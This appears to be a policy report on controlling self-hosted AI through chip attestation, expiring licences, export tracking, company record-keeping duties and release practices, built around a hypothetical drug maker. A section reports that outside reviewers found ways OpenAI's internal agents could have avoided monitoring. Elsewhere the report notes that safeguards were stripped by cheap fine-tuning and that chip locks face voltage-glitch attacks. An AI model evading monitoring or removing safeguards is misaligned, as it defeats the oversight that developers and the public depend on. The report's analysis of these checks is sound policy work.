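To prove which model it is running, a company would have to run it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The chip could compute a hash, a short code derived from the weights, and sign it. A regulator could then compare the hash with those of known models. The company might use a similar method to prove, without handing over the weights, that it had run a particular safety test.

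Fine-tuning limits what the regulator would learn. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the drug maker's fine-tuned model wouldn't match any on the regulator's list. The regulator could tell that the company had altered a model, which is common and usually legal, but not whether it had removed the safeguards.

Ansari thinks attestation of this kind still needs research. Studies that Ansari cites found that Nvidia's sealed environments didn't yet work across several chips, which very large models need, though Nvidia planned to change this. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, a comparable technology from Intel. Even if attestation worked perfectly, a company could attest to one model and run another outside the sealed environment, unless the chip blocked anything unattested.

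### Licences that expire

A chip could enforce a rule if it needed a licence to keep working. Ansari describes a design in which renewal works as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensing authority.
2. The authority returns a digitally signed licence that contains this number and an allowance of use.
3. The chip checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer built into it. Because each licence is tied to a new number, the owner can't reuse an old one.
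4. The chip counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, essential circuits stop and the chip becomes useless until the owner renews the licence.

The design puts thousands of these locks on each chip, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each lock takes about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand locks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects each lock would need more transistors once engineers added protection against known attacks, such as disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks a licence.

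None of these steps requires the chip to be online. An employee could carry the number out of a secure building on a memory stick and bring the licence back the same way. If the licence lasted a year, the authority might have to wait almost a year for a misused server to stop, but if it lasted only a week, a late delivery could shut down a hospital's AI.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, have proposed a milder version called offline licensing. When a licence expires, the chip would drop to 1% of its computing performance instead of stopping. Intel has already used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

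This penalty would restrict training much more than private use of a model. At 1% of its computing performance, an H100 could perform about three operations for each byte it reads from memory, instead of 300. Writing text for a single user takes about four operations per byte if the weights are stored at 4 bits, so with memory still at full speed, the drug maker's server could write for one person at up to about three-quarters of its usual maximum speed. It would be very slow for dozens of people at once, and fine-tuning would become impractical. Even if the memory also slowed to 1%, the server could write up to ten tokens per second with Amazon's Ergo, faster than most people read.

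A licence meant to stop dangerous questions to a local model would have to shut the chip down completely or slow it much further.

### Which mechanisms are ready?

Ansari's hardware study covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. These are different from the 20 in Ansari's survey of controls on running models, discussed earlier. Ansari rated the readiness of the hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. Six have versions at two stages and are counted twice, so the numbers in the table add up to 26.

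| Readiness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | 8 | Cloud billing records, site inspections, export controls |
| Near-term | 7 | Chip registers, software location checks, attestation with existing commercial technology |
| Needs research and development | 8 | Counters for a chip's operations, attestation that resists physical attack, built-in off switches |
| Speculative | 3 | Training runs that need several parties' digital approval |

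Ansari based the ratings on published work instead of testing any hardware, and used the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed.

Most of the mechanisms that are ready would do little about the drug maker, because they work through cloud companies, borders or large training runs. Software that recognises AI training from a machine's activity has reached 95% accuracy, but only when the operator cooperates. Electricity records can reveal a huge data centre, but the drug maker's 20 kilowatts would hardly stand out in a building full of laboratory equipment. The remaining option is site inspections, which need no new technology in the chips.

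The more powerful mechanisms are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### What Congress and Nvidia are doing

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including site audits and checks through landmark servers. In March 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that this version didn't require companies to add tracking technology or remote off switches, accepted some existing security practices and allowed waivers.

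The bill gained support in November, when Nvidia came under scrutiny over a Singapore customer, Megaspeed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed helped supply restricted chips to China. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the measure will probably become law, but it hasn't yet. By November the Trump administration had given lawmakers technical feedback without endorsing the chip bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

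The bill would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so regular stock counts might be enough. The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It would cover a Malaysian drug maker's new servers but not an American drug maker's.

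Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia nevertheless developed its own location feature, which Wccftech described as optional and able to show which country a chip was operating in. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The service already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

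It is unclear how strict the new requirement will be. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain exactly how it would verify locations. Customers install and manage the monitoring program themselves, so Nvidia may have to rely on contracts and site visits if they remove it. The requirement doesn't cover companies that buy chips for their own use.

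### Should governments regulate hardware instead of open weights?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* to let model weights circulate and put the controls in the hardware that runs them. He argues that restricting open-weight models may move the danger to where it is harder to see, because companies and countries that lose access could turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or tools their staff use in secret. Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Researchers removed them from an OpenAI model for less than $0.20 by fine-tuning it through the company's own service.

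Gomes proposes three initial rules for chips with suitable security features:

- The chips must produce a signed record of any training run above a set size.
- The most capable models may run only as identified copies on approved hardware.
- The chips must regularly confirm that they comply. If they miss a deadline, they lose some abilities but don't shut down immediately.

Governments would start with voluntary pilot projects on new chips and later require the features in all new production. Older chips would keep working without them. Gomes compares this to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries spent several years phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Chips without an internet connection could renew their licences offline.

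The evidence that restrictions displace risk is suggestive but indirect. Gomes cites a US case involving at least $160 million of smuggled Nvidia chips, but the smugglers were evading controls on chips, not on models. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden public AI tools, but employers had imposed those bans, and the tools were mostly online services. Neither example shows what would happen if a government restricted open weights.

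The proposed rules would also do little about the drug maker. Its fine-tuning would probably be too small to trigger the first rule. The second rule could cover a very capable open-weight model, but anyone can download another copy and run it on an older chip that doesn't check for approval.

### The chips already in use

New rules for chips take effect slowly because chips sold earlier keep working. Suppose the world's installed AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the required mechanism from a certain date. If no old chips are retired, they will provide 1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ of the total computing power n years after that date.

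| Years after the rule starts | Total computing power, compared with the start | Share on old chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 16% |
| 3 | 15.6 | 6% |

This is encouraging if the aim is to control the largest training runs. After three years, a developer that wanted to compete using only old chips would have access to a small and shrinking share of the world's computing power.

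But the amount of computing power on old chips hasn't fallen. A million old chips at the start would still be a million after three years, enough for 125,000 eight-chip servers like the drug maker's. Each server could run a model the size of Ergo, and better models over time as developers learn to get more ability from the same hardware. Some chips would be retired, but a company has little reason to replace a working server just to get a chip that reports to the government.

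Delay makes the problem larger. Development might take 18 months to four years, and if growth continued at the same rate, the stock of old chips would be about 4 to 39 times today's by the time the rule started.

Location checks could avoid much of this problem because they may need only a software update on some existing chips, including the H100. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware probably isn't secure enough, in which case reliable location checks may also need new chips. Built-in licences would certainly need new chips.

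### Objections

Privacy concerns depend on what the chip reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that checks based on reply times protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This is plausible for an occasional check of which country a chip is in. Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia much more, including how heavily the customer uses each chip. Records of which models a company runs would be even more sensitive. Ansari argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

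Nvidia objects mainly to remote off switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, argues that hackers could exploit a built-in switch, and that the same chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from 1993 that gave the US government a backdoor and turned out to have security flaws. This argument is strong against remote switches but weaker against location checks, which can't turn anything off.

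An expiring licence is somewhere in between. An intruder couldn't send the chip a shutdown command, but someone who attacked the licensing authority might block renewals for every customer at once.

Supporters of such locks reply that the locks don't have to be unbreakable. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Ordinary companies would mostly look for software flaws, which manufacturers can make hard to exploit. Well-funded criminals might try physical attacks on some chips. States could take chips apart in specialised laboratories, but doing this to thousands of chips would cost too much. Ansari therefore thinks locks should make cheating cost more than complying for the first two groups, and leave evidence when a state tampers with a chip. The drug maker belongs to the first group, so imperfect locks might be enough for it.

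A government could also use an off switch as a political weapon. China's internet regulator has already demanded documents from Nvidia about an alleged switch in its H20 chips, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia says there isn't one. But the US government cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models in June 2026, so foreign buyers have good reason to worry about a switch it controls.

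Gomes would require several governments to approve any shutdown, record every decision for independent auditors and make the powers expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards would make abuse harder. Ansari expects many states to reject a switch controlled by one country or a few chip-producing countries. Ansari suggests that shared control might solve this, but says nobody has yet designed it in detail.

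Tracking could also reduce manufacturers' sales. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told CRN that the new export rules were slowing business with honest customers. But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund similarly argues that officials could allow more exports if they could check where the chips went. Both points apply to location checks, but a chip that its seller's government could turn off would be much harder to sell.

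Buyers who dislike American controls may choose chips from elsewhere. For now, the most advanced factories belong to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, so a few governments could impose a common standard. China is investing heavily to end its dependence on these companies, and experts disagree about how far behind it is. One economic model that Ansari cites suggests very strict controls can backfire by encouraging a rival to develop its own technology faster. Running a finished AI model doesn't require the best chips, so Chinese chips could become good enough for self-hosting long before they match Nvidia's for training.

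Finally, most of these proposals leave out consumer hardware, although a gaming computer can run a useful model. Eighteen of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming chips have enough memory to hold Ergo's weights at 4 bits, though the slower connections between the chips would make the model harder to run well. If only data-centre chips carried locks, some companies would probably build servers from gaming chips to avoid them. Extending the rules to gaming chips would close this gap, but officials would then be monitoring machines in millions of homes. According to research Ansari cites, a threshold low enough to cover small models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

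## Can oversight attach to the company instead of the machine?

A lock on new data-centre chips does not affect old chips or gaming computers. A duty on the company would cover every machine it uses, including rented servers, satellites and employees' laptops. But the company would write most of the records itself, so outsiders would need a way to detect false ones.

### The case for regulating developers as firms

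Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for attaching oversight to the company in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They focus on the five to ten American firms that build the most capable models. They think a law should first identify these firms and then address everything risky they do, instead of starting from particular models or uses.

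Laws that regulate models usually rely on a threshold for the computing used in training, such as 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024 that beat many leading models at maths and coding because it reasoned at length before answering. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. Regulators would also have to decide which computing counts as training, which isn't obvious when a developer uses one model to generate practice data for another or restarts a failed run from a saved copy. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these questions, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

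Some risks come from how a developer operates or how its models combine, rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own one model that is skilled at acting autonomously and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, and the two could be more dangerous together than apart.

HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, is an example of regulating AI by its uses. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies whose AI made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Rules on use also put the burden on the wrong people for some risks, since a company that uses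 a model can rarely tell whether the model learned during training to deceive.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an example, that the rules cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what the duties should be, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. One option is for developers to report at fixed intervals on new abilities in any model they are training, storing or using. This would help with the internal models that Kwon and Casper worry about, which can change daily, because nobody would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one.

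A developer could try to stay below the trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators already deal with this tactic by asking who controls the subsidiaries, and an attempt would be easy to notice because so few firms are involved.

### From developers to ordinary companies

The drug maker spends far less than $1 billion a year on developing AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the best, and say they have no very good answer for that case. The open-weight model that turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks suggests that such abilities have already begun to spread, at least in hacking.

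Part of their reasoning, a contrast between banks and medicines, still applies to deployers. US law regulates medicines one product at a time because a pill doesn't normally become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight, so the law regulates the bank. The drug maker's AI is more like a bank's products than the company's pills in this respect, because someone in the IT department could remove the filter or give the model access to the purchasing system in an afternoon.

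The argument from small numbers doesn't apply to deployers, because a regulator could get to know ten developers well but not every company that owns a server. Ball and Ramakrishnan complain that the Texas bill would burden huge numbers of ordinary businesses, and the same complaint could apply to any duty on deployers.

### What the law could require

Legislators could choose from several instruments, most of which already exist in other fields.

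| Instrument | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The company lists every AI system, its purpose and the person in charge of it | Leaves out systems that managers don't know about |
| Mandatory logs | The company keeps prompts, answers and agents' actions for a set period | The company writes them |
| Responsible officer | A named manager signs that the inventory and logs are complete | The manager may sign without checking |
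| Outside audit | An independent firm compares the records with other evidence | The company usually pays the auditor |
| Incident reports | The company tells an authority about serious failures by a deadline | The company must notice the failure and admit it |
| Whistleblower protection | The law forbids retaliation against staff who report wrongdoing, and may reward them | Someone must know and be willing to report |
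| Liability | People harmed by the AI can sue | They must know that AI harmed them |
| Insurance | An insurer pays claims, and sets prices and conditions | Covers only losses that someone claims |
| Safe harbour | A company that followed set practices faces smaller penalties or none | May reward good paperwork over good conduct |

Liability alone could lead companies to keep less evidence. If a rejected applicant can use the drug maker's logs to win a lawsuit, the company's lawyers may advise it to stop keeping them. A legal duty to keep logs would remove that option. The law could also require courts to assume that a missing record would have supported the applicant.

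Insurers have their own reason to want an inventory, since they can't price a risk they know nothing about. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Few companies used such AI in 2021, so the growth probably began from a small number. The report also found large gaps in what standard policies cover. An insurer that sold cover for these losses could insist on logs and spending limits. It would have little reason to look for a biased ranking that no applicant had discovered, because that wouldn't lead to a claim.

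An employee may be the only person able to report an AI system that is missing from the inventory. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers for useful information. In the year to September 2025, it received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, and awarded about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers, an average of $1.25 million each (SEC, 2026). California's SB 53 protects some staff at leading AI developers, but it wouldn't protect the drug maker's server administrator.

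### Banks and their models

US bank regulators have supervised the models that banks use since April 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered statistical models used for tasks such as scoring borrowers and estimating losses. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the guidance addressed all banks the two agencies supervised, whatever their size. The guidance applied whenever a bank relied on a model, no matter whose computer the model ran on.

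The regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps many of the same ideas:

- The bank keeps an inventory with enough detail to understand the risks of each model and of all of them together.
- It generally tests a model before first use, then monitors whether the model still works as conditions change.
- Experts provide "effective challenge". They need the knowledge to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get it changed.
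- The bank must understand models it buys, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret.

At the drug maker, effective challenge would mean that someone outside the personnel department tests the ranking system and has the authority to stop it. The advice on vendors' models would also help, because the company has its model's weights but probably not the training data.

The Federal Reserve describes inventories as common practice among banks, which is good evidence that large companies can keep them. But the new guidance is weaker than this list suggests. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents,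 on the ground that they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring formula but not a language model like the drug maker's.

Examiners have been asking about those systems anyway. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June that examiners were asking banks to map their AI use in areas such as lending and describe their off switches. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), regulators also wanted to know whether banks could audit their agents' decisions and whether they used Chinese models, and neither question depends on where the model runs.

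On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" among the things banks should consider. The framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may question a bank that can't explain what its agent did.

These questions work because examiners visit banks regularly, whereas nobody routinely asks the drug maker about its hiring software. If Congress extended the bank guidance to all companies without also providing examiners, many would write inventories that no official ever read. Even in banking, the examiners' role is disputed. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged regulators to reverse recent limits on examiners' powers, which she says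 leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

### The messages that banks didn't keep

US securities firms have had to keep business records since the 1930s, and the rules now cover text messages. An employee who discusses a trade on a private phone creates a business record on a device the firm doesn't control. An engineer who pastes company code into a model on a laptop does the same, but few laws require anyone to keep the result.

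In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay $200 million for failing to keep work messages sent by personal text and WhatsApp. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, had demanded certain communications from the bank while investigating its trading. The CFTC then received messages from a third party showing that JPMorgan's traders had been using these channels (CFTC, 2021). The bank should have handed over some of the traders' messages.

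The bank's policy prohibited this, but supervisors did it too. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the practice was firm-wide and nobody there hid it. The missing messages delayed the SEC's access to evidence in several investigations, and some of the evidence was lost for good. The bank paid $125 million of the penalty to the SEC and $75 million to the CFTC.

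The SEC then investigated other firms and invited them to report themselves. In August 2024, 26 firms settled for more than $390 million in total. BCLP's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Nets 26 More Settlements* (2024) lists penalties of $400,000 to $50 million per firm, reduced for three that had reported themselves. A month later Qatalyst Partners, which had reported itself and corrected the problem, paid nothing. InvestmentNews' *SEC hits nearly a dozen firms with $88M in penalties* put the total from both agencies at more than $3.28 billion over four years.

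Under new leadership, the SEC has since disowned the campaign. It says that its 95 cases since the 2022 fiscal year, with penalties of $2.3 billion, identified no direct harm to investors and misallocated the agency's resources. But it has refused to reopen settlements for firms that wanted the milder terms others got later, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on 30 November that the SEC had begun the process of lightening investment advisers' record-keeping duties.

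The SEC's criticism is partly right. An average penalty of about $24 million is high for missing messages if nobody can show what was in them. But missing records make harm harder to find, so a lack of proven harm doesn't show that the records were unimportant. Legislators could set moderate penalties for poor record-keeping and much higher ones for destroying or inventing records.

How the CFTC discovered the problem may matter more for AI than the size of the penalties. A message has a sender and a recipient, so JPMorgan's missing messages still existed on someone else's phone. When a chemist asks the drug maker's model a question, no second person has a copy. An outsider can check the company's logs against independent evidence only where the AI's work leaves the company, for instance as an order or a rejection letter.

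### Three weeks inside OpenAI

OpenAI tried a more direct check in July and August 2026, when it let two outside researchers examine the system that monitors its internal AI agents. One came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, and the other from the safety organisation Redwood Research. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they spent three weeks on the review, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff.

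The reviewers found several ways agents could have avoided monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* adds that some of the agents' activity wasn't eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

The review is encouraging evidence that outsiders can find new problems in a few weeks if a company gives them real access. It is a weaker model of public accountability, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. The company could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it removed.

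OpenAI also chose to take part, and a company with something to hide probably wouldn't. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot assessment of their internal agents, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so voluntary reviews can reach several leading developers. They would be hard to extend to everyone else, because two experts working for three weeks is six weeks of work, and the same review at 1,000 companies would take one expert more than 100 years.

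### A duty for the drug maker

A workable duty for the drug maker would have to be much simpler. It could start with an inventory with one entry for each of the model's three uses. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* summarises a law firm's advice to banks on what to record for each AI tool: its authorised purpose, the data and systems it can reach, what it can do alone and which decisions need human approval. The drug maker could use the same headings and add the model's version and the name of the person in charge.

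The logs would differ by use:

| Use | What the company logs | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Prompts, answers, filter alerts and any change to the filter | Very little outside the company |
| Ranking applicants | The application, instructions, model version, ranking and final human decision | Applicants' own copies and the company's replies |
| Placing orders | The agent's instructions and actions, the order and any human approval | Suppliers' invoices and bank payments |

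The company would keep these logs for two years, which should be long enough for most complaints to surface. It would also record each fine-tuning job and keep a copy of every model version it had used, so that an investigator could rerun any version.

Once a year, a senior manager outside the IT department would sign a statement that the inventory was complete, that logging had been on throughout and that any gaps appeared on an attached list. Signing would give the manager a personal reason to ask questions. If the law required the company to send the statement to a US federal agency, knowingly lying in it would be a crime, even if the AI had done no harm.

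An outside auditor would then test the statement. In earlier settlements over missing messages, the SEC required some firms to hire an independent consultant. In January 2025 settlements, it accepted a review by the firms' own internal auditors, according to BCLP's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. An internal review is cheaper, but an outsider can more easily challenge the manager who signed. The regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company, to make the auditor less dependent on the company.

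Some simple mathematics would make it hard to rewrite the logs later. After each entry, the software would compute a hash (the kind of short code described earlier) from that entry and the code before it:

new code = hash(new entry + previous code)

Every night the company would send the auditor the latest code, which wouldn't reveal any prompts. If someone altered or deleted an old entry, all the later codes would change, and the last one would no longer match the auditor's copy. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since that night, but not that the log was true or complete to begin with.

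To look for missing entries, the auditor would start from a list that the company's AI staff didn't write. For example, the auditor could pick rejected applicants at random from the company's e-mails and ask for the log of each ranking. If a share *f* of the rankings has no log, the chance of finding at least one gap in a sample of *n* applicants is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the logs were missing, an auditor who sampled 60 applicants would find a gap about 95% of the time. With 1% missing, the chance would fall to 45%. The auditor could test the purchasing agents the same way, by picking payments from the bank statement and tracing each one to the agent's instructions.

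The research logs are harder to check. The software that runs the model can count its tokens, so if it counted 100 million on a day when the logs contain only 60 million, some use of the model bypassed the logging. The auditor could also rerun logged questions and look for logged answers that the model would be unlikely to give. But the same administrator may control the counter, the logs and the model. A colleague would be more likely than these checks to expose a false research record.

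The company would also report serious incidents, such as an agent far exceeding its spending limit or someone switching off the filter without permission. The United States has no general AI regulator, so these reports would have to go to whichever agency already handles that kind of harm.

### Careless and dishonest companies

Much of this would work well for a company that is merely careless. It may have no logs because nobody thought to switch them on, or no list of its AI systems because each department set up its own. Having to keep an inventory would make the company look for these systems, and a named officer would have to track down missing entries. A safe harbour makes sense here because the company would gain by reporting a mistake early, as Qatalyst did.

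A company could hide some of its AI use by keeping perfect logs on its two official servers and running the sensitive work on a third. The codes would match and the auditor's samples would look fine, as long as the hidden work left no trace in e-mails or payments. Only an employee, a supplier or a search would be likely to reveal the third server. A large reward might persuade an employee to report it despite the risk to their career.

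Many companies will fall between these two. JPMorgan had a sensible policy, and its supervisors broke it openly for years. A drug maker could similarly forbid unapproved models while its managers used them on their laptops to save time. The bank's experience suggests that a written policy achieves little until someone outside the company compares it with what staff do.

Record-keeping duties still make concealment harder. A company that is required to keep logs can't excuse their absence by saying that it never kept any. It has to explain the gap or invent records that agree with its e-mails, payments and employees' memories. Investigators may find it easier to prove that a record was false than to prove what the missing prompts contained.

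### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Storage would cost very little. If each of the drug maker's staff generated 50,000 tokens a day, as assumed earlier, and sent the model ten times as many, the company would have to store about 1.1 billion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.1 terabytes in a year of 250 working days, which fits on one ordinary disk. Agents working around the clock would add to this, but storage would still be cheap compared with the servers.

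The main expense would be staff to maintain the inventory, investigate alerts and answer the auditor. A company with 2,000 employees could probably give this work to its existing compliance team, but a firm of 20 might have to hire somebody. The cost could also discourage harmless experiments. FedScoop reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, is asking for advice on how its examiners can distinguish unsafe use of technology from controlled experiments. One solution would be to require only an inventory entry for a trial that affects no customers, applicants or payments.

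Trade secrets are a good reason to keep the logs inside the company. Under the duty sketched above, the auditor would receive codes every night and see records only in samples, on the company's premises. OpenAI's reviewers worked under similar conditions, using computers that the company supplied and kept in the building. But a company shouldn't be able to remove embarrassing findings by calling them secret. The auditor could send the full report to the regulator in confidence, and the public version could show how much the company had removed.

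Employees' privacy is a harder objection to answer. A log that helps an applicant prove discrimination also records everything the staff asked the model, perhaps including questions about an illness or a difficult boss. Securities firms faced a similar problem with private phones. Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* describes firms that gave staff work phones or approved messaging apps, which kept business messages separate from private ones. The drug maker could tell staff that it logs the company model and ask them to use something else for private questions. It could also bar managers from browsing the logs and record who opens them. Some chemists would still ask fewer questions if they knew someone might read them.

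### Where could a threshold lie?

Any duty on companies has to begin at some size or level of risk. The bank guidance and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal each suggest a figure, but neither would cover the drug maker.

| Possible threshold | Would it cover the drug maker? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion a year spent on developing AI | No | Leaves out almost every company that only uses AI |
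| $30 billion in assets | Almost certainly not | Wealth is a poor guide to how a company uses AI |
| 250 employees | Yes | Leaves out small firms with dangerous uses |
| Eight data-centre AI chips | Yes, it has 16 | Companies could use gaming chips, and small systems keep improving |
| A listed use, such as hiring | Yes, for ranking applicants | A vague list could cover almost anything |

The number of employees is easy to check and hard to disguise, since tax authorities already know it. It also roughly tracks how many people a hiring system affects and whether the company can afford a compliance officer. But it is almost useless for judging the risks of a company's research, because a biotechnology firm with 12 staff could ask a model more dangerous questions than a supermarket chain with 50,000.

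Combining a threshold based on company size with one based on use would probably work better than choosing one. Companies with more than 250 employees would keep an inventory and name a responsible officer, whatever they used AI for. Companies of any size would keep logs for a short list of uses, such as deciding whom to hire or designing biological agents. Ball and Ramakrishnan distrust rules based on use, so the list would need tight definitions. For hiring, it could cover systems that rank or reject people but not those that only place advertisements, which would avoid the worst problem with the Texas bill.

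Officials would still have trouble finding the 12-person biotechnology firm, because it would be too small for the inventory and they might not know that it used AI. Laboratories already need permits and safety approvals for some dangerous organisms, so officials could start by asking each applicant whether it uses AI to design such organisms.

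## Can control be applied before a model arrives or after its output leaves?

The 12-person biotechnology firm may not be on any official's list, but it had to get its model from a developer and has to buy its DNA from a supplier. A government that can't see what happens on the firm's computers could try to influence which models developers publish. It could also ask the firm's suppliers, banks and other outside contacts to check the firm's requests.

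### Why nobody can undo a release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, store them offline and pass them on. In February 2023 Meta tried to keep some control over its first LLaMA model by giving the weights only to researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 3*. Stanford researchers soon turned the model into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They took Alpaca offline because of safety concerns, but the instructions for rebuilding it are still public.

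Licence terms don't help much. Some developers hardly try to restrict use. Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets users do almost anything with it. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released the model the day after the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, and advertised it as available across borders.

A stricter licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but the developer first has to discover the breach. Casper and colleagues describe tests that compare two sets of weights to determine whether one model was derived from the other. The drug maker's fine-tuned weights never leave its servers, so the developer would need a court order or an employee's help to run such a test.

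### Testing and staged release

Since publication is permanent, developers need to look for dangers before release, including those that users could add. OpenAI did this when it tested the deliberately harmful copy of gpt-oss-120b described earlier. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Even a careful test can't cover everything users may do later. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a model can become more capable without any change to the model itself. Users can let it reason for longer, connect it to better tools or give it data that the developer never had. In one example the paper cites, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models after researchers found a better way to combine its attempts at an answer. The drug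 maker's unpublished laboratory results are a modest example of such data, though Goemans and colleagues mainly have in mind things like government secrets.

This matters more for open-weight models, because the developer can't add protections later and has to anticipate every technique that people will invent for as long as copies exist.

Staged release can help with this. A developer could offer a model online for several months and see how customers misuse it before deciding whether to publish the weights. It could also publish most of the model but keep some layers on its own server. Casper and colleagues point out that this slows the model down, because data must travel to that server and back for every token, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. A company using such a model also wouldn't fully host it, so the developer could still cut off access.

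Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving leading US developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The plan would get more models published, but developers that accepted it would also face an outside check before each irreversible release.

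### Can a model stay safe after someone alters it?

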